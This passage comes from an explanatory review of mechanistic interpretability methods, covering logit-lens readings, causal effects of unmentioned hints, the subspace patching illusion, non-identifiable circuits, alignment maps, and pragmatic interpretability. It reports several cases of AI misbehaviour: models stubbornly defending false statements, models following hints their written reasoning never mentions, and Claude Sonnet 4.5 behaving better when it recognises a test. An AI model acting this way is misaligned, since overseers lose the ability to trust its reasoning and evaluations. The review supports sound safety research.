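If the probability of disbelief starts at 50 per cent, finding nothing with a lens that detects 90 per cent of cases reduces it to 9 per cent, while finding nothing with one that detects 30 per cent reduces it only to 41 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate $d$ for the trained model, because there is no independent record of its disbelief.

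After a user had challenged a false statement twice, the trained model still defended it in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Across models, fewer readings of falsity therefore went with firmer answers. Within the trained model, however, the readings did not predict which statements it would give up (rank correlation 0.03). They became somewhat predictive after further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt (rank correlation −0.37).

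### Measuring the effect of an unmentioned hint

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The models often switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava combined a lens with causal measurements to find out whether the hint had still influenced the answer through that reasoning.

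Zaman and Srivastava first applied the logit lens to the outputs of attention blocks while the models wrote reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. Words such as "professor" sometimes appeared among the top five readings, often near the word "answer", at contrasts such as "however", or where the model numbered a new step. They acknowledge that these readings don't show whether the reasoning affected the answer.

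To measure that, they separated the hint's influence into two effects. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it. The model's reasoning in the two cases is $c$ and $c_h$, and $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the model's reasoning is kept as it was without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.35 with only the hint added, and 0.30 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.20. The two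 need not add up to the full effect of the hint, because the hint and the new reasoning may reinforce each other.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for the three smaller models (two from the Llama 3 family and Gemma-3-4B) on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint stated the answer in metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct options in the examples. In Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

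This is good evidence that a hint can influence a model through its reasoning without being mentioned there. However, the language model used to check for mentions of the hint detected only 31 per cent of those that people found, so some of the reasoning selected for not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured the effects of changing the written text, not the hidden states where "professor" was readable through the lens. A researcher could connect the lens readings to the measured effects by removing the "professor" direction from those states while the model writes its reasoning, then checking whether the indirect effect shrinks. If it doesn't, the readable word may have been a by-product of the hint.

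### Which combinations show use

A reading and an intervention give the strongest support when both are made on the same signal in the same run. The table shows how to interpret the possible results.

| Reading in an ordinary run | Effect of changing the same signal | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Property found | Output changes as predicted | The model probably used the property |
| Property found | No change | The property was unused, or the model had another copy |
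| Property not found | Output changes | The signal can control the output, but may not normally do so |
| Property not found | No change | The property was absent, or both methods missed it |

The prediction needs to be specific. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped "Texas" for "California" at the word "Dallas", Gemma answered "Sacramento". Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that answer, but many kinds of damage could lower BERT's accuracy. If a researcher can only erase a property, she needs the controls from amnesic probing and should check that the property doesn't reappear in later layers. If erasing it has no effect, she should also look for other copies of it.

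Researchers who favour decoders reply that many uses of a reading don't depend on whether the model uses the signal that the probe detects. A warning system for wrong answers, for example, only needs to predict errors. Mann and colleagues describe their probes as correlational but still recommend them for monitoring, provided the probes reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on new data. Dong and colleagues built a probe for hidden instructions that helped prevent attacks, even though they could not establish exactly what it detected.

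This reply is sound for monitoring, but a correlation can fail when the task changes. On POPE, PaliGemma's probe did better than the probability of the model's own answer. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, it did worse, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.89. A monitoring probe therefore needs to be tested on the kind of data it will be used on, and further training of the model can make those tests out of date.

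## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

Many sets of attention weights can give a head the same output. Similarly, even when changing a hidden state has exactly the effect a researcher predicted, another explanation of the computation might have predicted the same effect.

### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a whole hidden state copies everything in it. To locate a single property, researchers often patch one direction and leave the rest alone. If $a$ is the signal they copy from, $b$ is the signal they change and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched signal is

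$$b' = b + (a \cdot v - b \cdot v)\, v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching one subspace of a hidden state with values from another run can change the output through a part of the model that was inactive in both runs.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the output equals the second. On natural inputs, the first number is 1 for some prompts and 0 for others, and the second is always 0. A researcher patches from (1, 0) into (0, 0) along the diagonal, $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The two states differ by 0.71 in that direction, so the patched state is (0.5, 0.5) and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. Patching either number alone would have left the output at 0, because the output does not depend on the first number and the second is 0 in both states.

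Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected, because it varies but can't affect the output, and the second dormant, because it could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. The diagonal combines the two directions, so a difference in the disconnected number moves the dormant number to a value it never takes naturally.

Feed-forward networks have many disconnected directions, which are directions in their hidden activations that have no effect on the network's output. Each feed-forward network in Llama 3.1 8B maps 14,336 hidden activations to 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 independent directions are disconnected.

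Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, returning to GPT-2 Small and the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They wanted the direction that records which name comes first, so they patched from sentences with the names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". Among other places, they searched a feed-forward network in layer 8 that earlier work had found unimportant for this task.

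| Signal patched in the feed-forward network | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |

Patching the whole network slightly strengthened the model's average preference for the correct name, yet patching one direction inside it reduced that preference by almost half. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of this effect. A direction trained on the residual stream after the same layer kept most of its effect after a similar removal, changing 63.1 per cent of answers instead of 74.8 per cent.

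The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had shown little sign of them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so such an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway even if the layer never stored the fact.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search (DAS), reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that Makelov et al.'s results are ordinary facts about how networks represent information.

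Both papers discuss a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. If the input is 1, copying the third number from a run with input 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. But patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), which also makes the output 5.

Wu and colleagues argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test because even the third number fails it. In their calculation, the patch then raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect. However, they leave the remaining direction shorter than 1, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. They write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it restores the output to 5. The illusory diagonal also passes the rescaled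 test, because only one direction in the hidden state can affect a single output number. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the test works in GPT-2.

Their objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The trained direction in the feed-forward network changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that halving the logit difference can be trivial, since it may only lower the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and leave the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three that each remove half the preference could together reverse the answer.

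The two groups also disagree about whether one direction is the true one. Wu and colleagues compare the small network to the sum $x - x + x$, which can be said to copy $x$ in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the small network's hidden state would exchange the roles of the faithful and illusory directions, but reply that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix signals from separate components. This is a good reason to prefer the residual-stream explanation, but it comes from knowledge of the architecture and not from the success of the patch.

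### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in networks small enough to search extensively. They call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logic gates in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

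Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if swapping those neurons' values between inputs always changed the output as the formula predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for both formulas. The interventions therefore did not settle which formula the network used or where it computed the steps.

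As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals probably exaggerate how many interesting alternatives there are. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so many labellings can fit them. The circuits also didn't have to be minimal, and some may differ only in connections that have no effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, which suggests that a richer task rules out some explanations.

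It did not solve the problem in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network therefore has at least that many if it has any. Nobody can search Llama this way, but there is some reason to expect similar trouble, since in GPT-2 a smaller set of heads did about as well as the published circuit on one of its main tests.

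### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Matching an algorithm to a network becomes too easy if the rule for matching them can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Researchers call such a match a causal abstraction if interventions on the algorithm and on the network have corresponding effects. To look for one, they use an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They assign some coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, replace them with values from another input, and convert the result back:

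$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h_a) + (1-m) \odot \phi(h_b)\big)$$

Here $h_a$ is the hidden state that supplies the copied values, $h_b$ is the one that receives them, and $m$ is 1 for the chosen coordinates and 0 for the rest. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

DAS allows only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this limit, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

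- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer;
- some hidden state at each layer leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

If every hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently complex map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and return a hidden state that produces the required answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and respond to the hidden state it receives.

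Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of sentence as the GPT-2 study. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. On models with random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out examples, so the maps had learned more than a list of training pairs. The models with random weights can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

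Linear maps were more informative. In the largest model, their accuracy rose during training along with the model's ability, and approached 100 per cent only at the end. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. But in a simpler network, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their nonlinear maps.

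Requiring maps to be linear makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm less trivial, because a linear map can do less of the computation itself. But this assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, which a linear map could miss. They see no principled way to choose how complex a map should be, the same problem that Hewitt and Liang found with probes. Linearity also doesn't prevent the patching illusion, which can arise from patching a single direction. A sensible minimum is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model and distrust any method that does equally well on both.

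### Uncertain answers in tests of interpretability agents

Researchers have begun to give this work to AI agents, and need reference explanations to score them against. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that could run the logit lens, inspect attention patterns and patch components. They asked it to explain each component of six published circuits, in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B, and used GPT-5 to compare its explanations with the experts'. The agent agreed with the experts fairly often, but overall it did no better than Claude answering in one step from a fixed set of results.

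Some disagreements came from problems with the experts' explanations. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may suit the original task, but an agent that rejected it would lose marks for a reasonable conclusion.

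Agreement with a published answer can be misleading too. Claude could list the heads and roles in the GPT-2 circuit for names without running any experiments, so it had evidently memorised the published answer. To test whether it also used the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled numbers into its experimental results. Its accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70 per cent, then fell sharply. Claude therefore didn't rely on memory alone, but either memory or the remaining evidence could explain its success with moderately corrupted results.

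They also propose a score that needs no reference explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On five of the tasks, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups. On a task about acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16, but the agent's average was −0.02. The score tests only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe their function wrongly.

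### Asking for stricter criteria

Some researchers respond by setting stricter criteria for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, an obvious criterion, did not narrow the possible explanations of their networks to one. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron.

Completeness is a more demanding requirement because researchers would have to show by intervention that the parts of the model an explanation leaves out don't affect the output. This would exclude many circuits that reproduce an output but leave out other components that contribute to it.

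Testing explanations on new inputs can decide between them without a list of every alternative. Suppose one researcher thinks a head copies any name that appears only once, and another thinks it copies the first name in the prompt. Both predict "Mary" if every test sentence begins "Mary and John" and later repeats "John". If the opening is changed to "John and Mary", the first researcher still predicts "Mary" but the second predicts "John". The new inputs need to differ from the old ones in a way that separates the explanations, because Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on held-out sentences of the same kind even when the model was random.

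Wu and colleagues apply a similar standard to Makelov and colleagues' experiments on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the answer from the other prompt, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable, and propose a common framework for evaluating these claims.

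Stricter criteria leave fewer explanations to choose from, but checking completeness takes a lot of computation in a large model, and a rule that favours simple or linear explanations will reject a true one that is neither. Even then, more than one explanation may meet the criteria. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

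### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and are chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a real goal, such as making AI safer. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who also co-wrote the paper on the patching illusion, presented this as an alternative to seeking complete understanding of a model.

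The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's hidden states, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This showed that the original result was too optimistic, but it doesn't by itself establish that the direction represents only recognition of tests.

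The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for proxy tasks. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well they reconstructed hidden states with few active features. Better scores were a poor guide to whether the features were useful. The team learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it now recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing before developing complicated ones.

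Under this standard, it matters less that several explanations fit. If two accounts of a circuit lead to the same successful intervention, a researcher can use either. The team claims that its approach looks more promising than more ambitious work, but not that such work is useless or bound to fail.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that under this approach, work will survive because it beats simpler methods on a task, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the team's post objects that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, without a clear practical goal.

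The pragmatic approach also loses a way to choose between explanations that work equally well on the proxy task but predict different behaviour in other situations. Suppose subtracting a direction makes a model misbehave more often in tests. The model may no longer recognise the tests, or the edit may have made it less cautious in general. Either way, the edit exposes behaviour that the original test missed, but only the first explanation implies that the unedited model would behave the same way whenever it failed to recognise a test.
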